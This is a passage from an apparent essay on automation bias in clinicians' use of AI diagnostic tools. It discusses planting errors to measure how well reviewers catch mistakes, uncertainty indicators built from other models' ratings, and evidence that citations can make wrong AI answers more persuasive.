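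Planting errors is also the fastest way to find out whether checking works. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted mistakes, her true rate is probably between 57 and 83 percent. Checking those 50 cases takes about four hours at five minutes each. If the AI is wrong once in 200 cases, she would have to check about 10,000 real cases to see 50 mistakes. The planted mistakes need to resemble real ones, and someone has to make sure none of them reaches a patient.

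The best trial supports showing people how uncertain the AI's recommendations are. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an average rating from three other language models and a red, yellow or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 percent interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

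That is a useful gain, and it requires only running three more models and very little of the doctor's time. But the test may have overstated how well the lights work. The experimenters had inserted the errors, so there was little reason to expect the other models to make the same ones. When language models make real mistakes, they often make the same ones, and then the light would be green when it should be red. A hospital should therefore test the lights on mistakes the AI made itself.

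Explanations and sources are a less reliable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases. When they saw no such support, they kept it in 23 of 25. A citation can make a wrong answer look better than it is, although these samples are small and doctors whom the AI had already persuaded may have judged its sources more favorably.

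Sources would help more if they made a proper check faster. Instead of listing three articles, software could show the exact sentence that supports a dose or a diagnosis next to the patient's test results. If that cut a proper check from five minutes to 30 seconds, checking 200 cases to find one mistake would take an hour and 40 minutes instead of nearly 17 hours.
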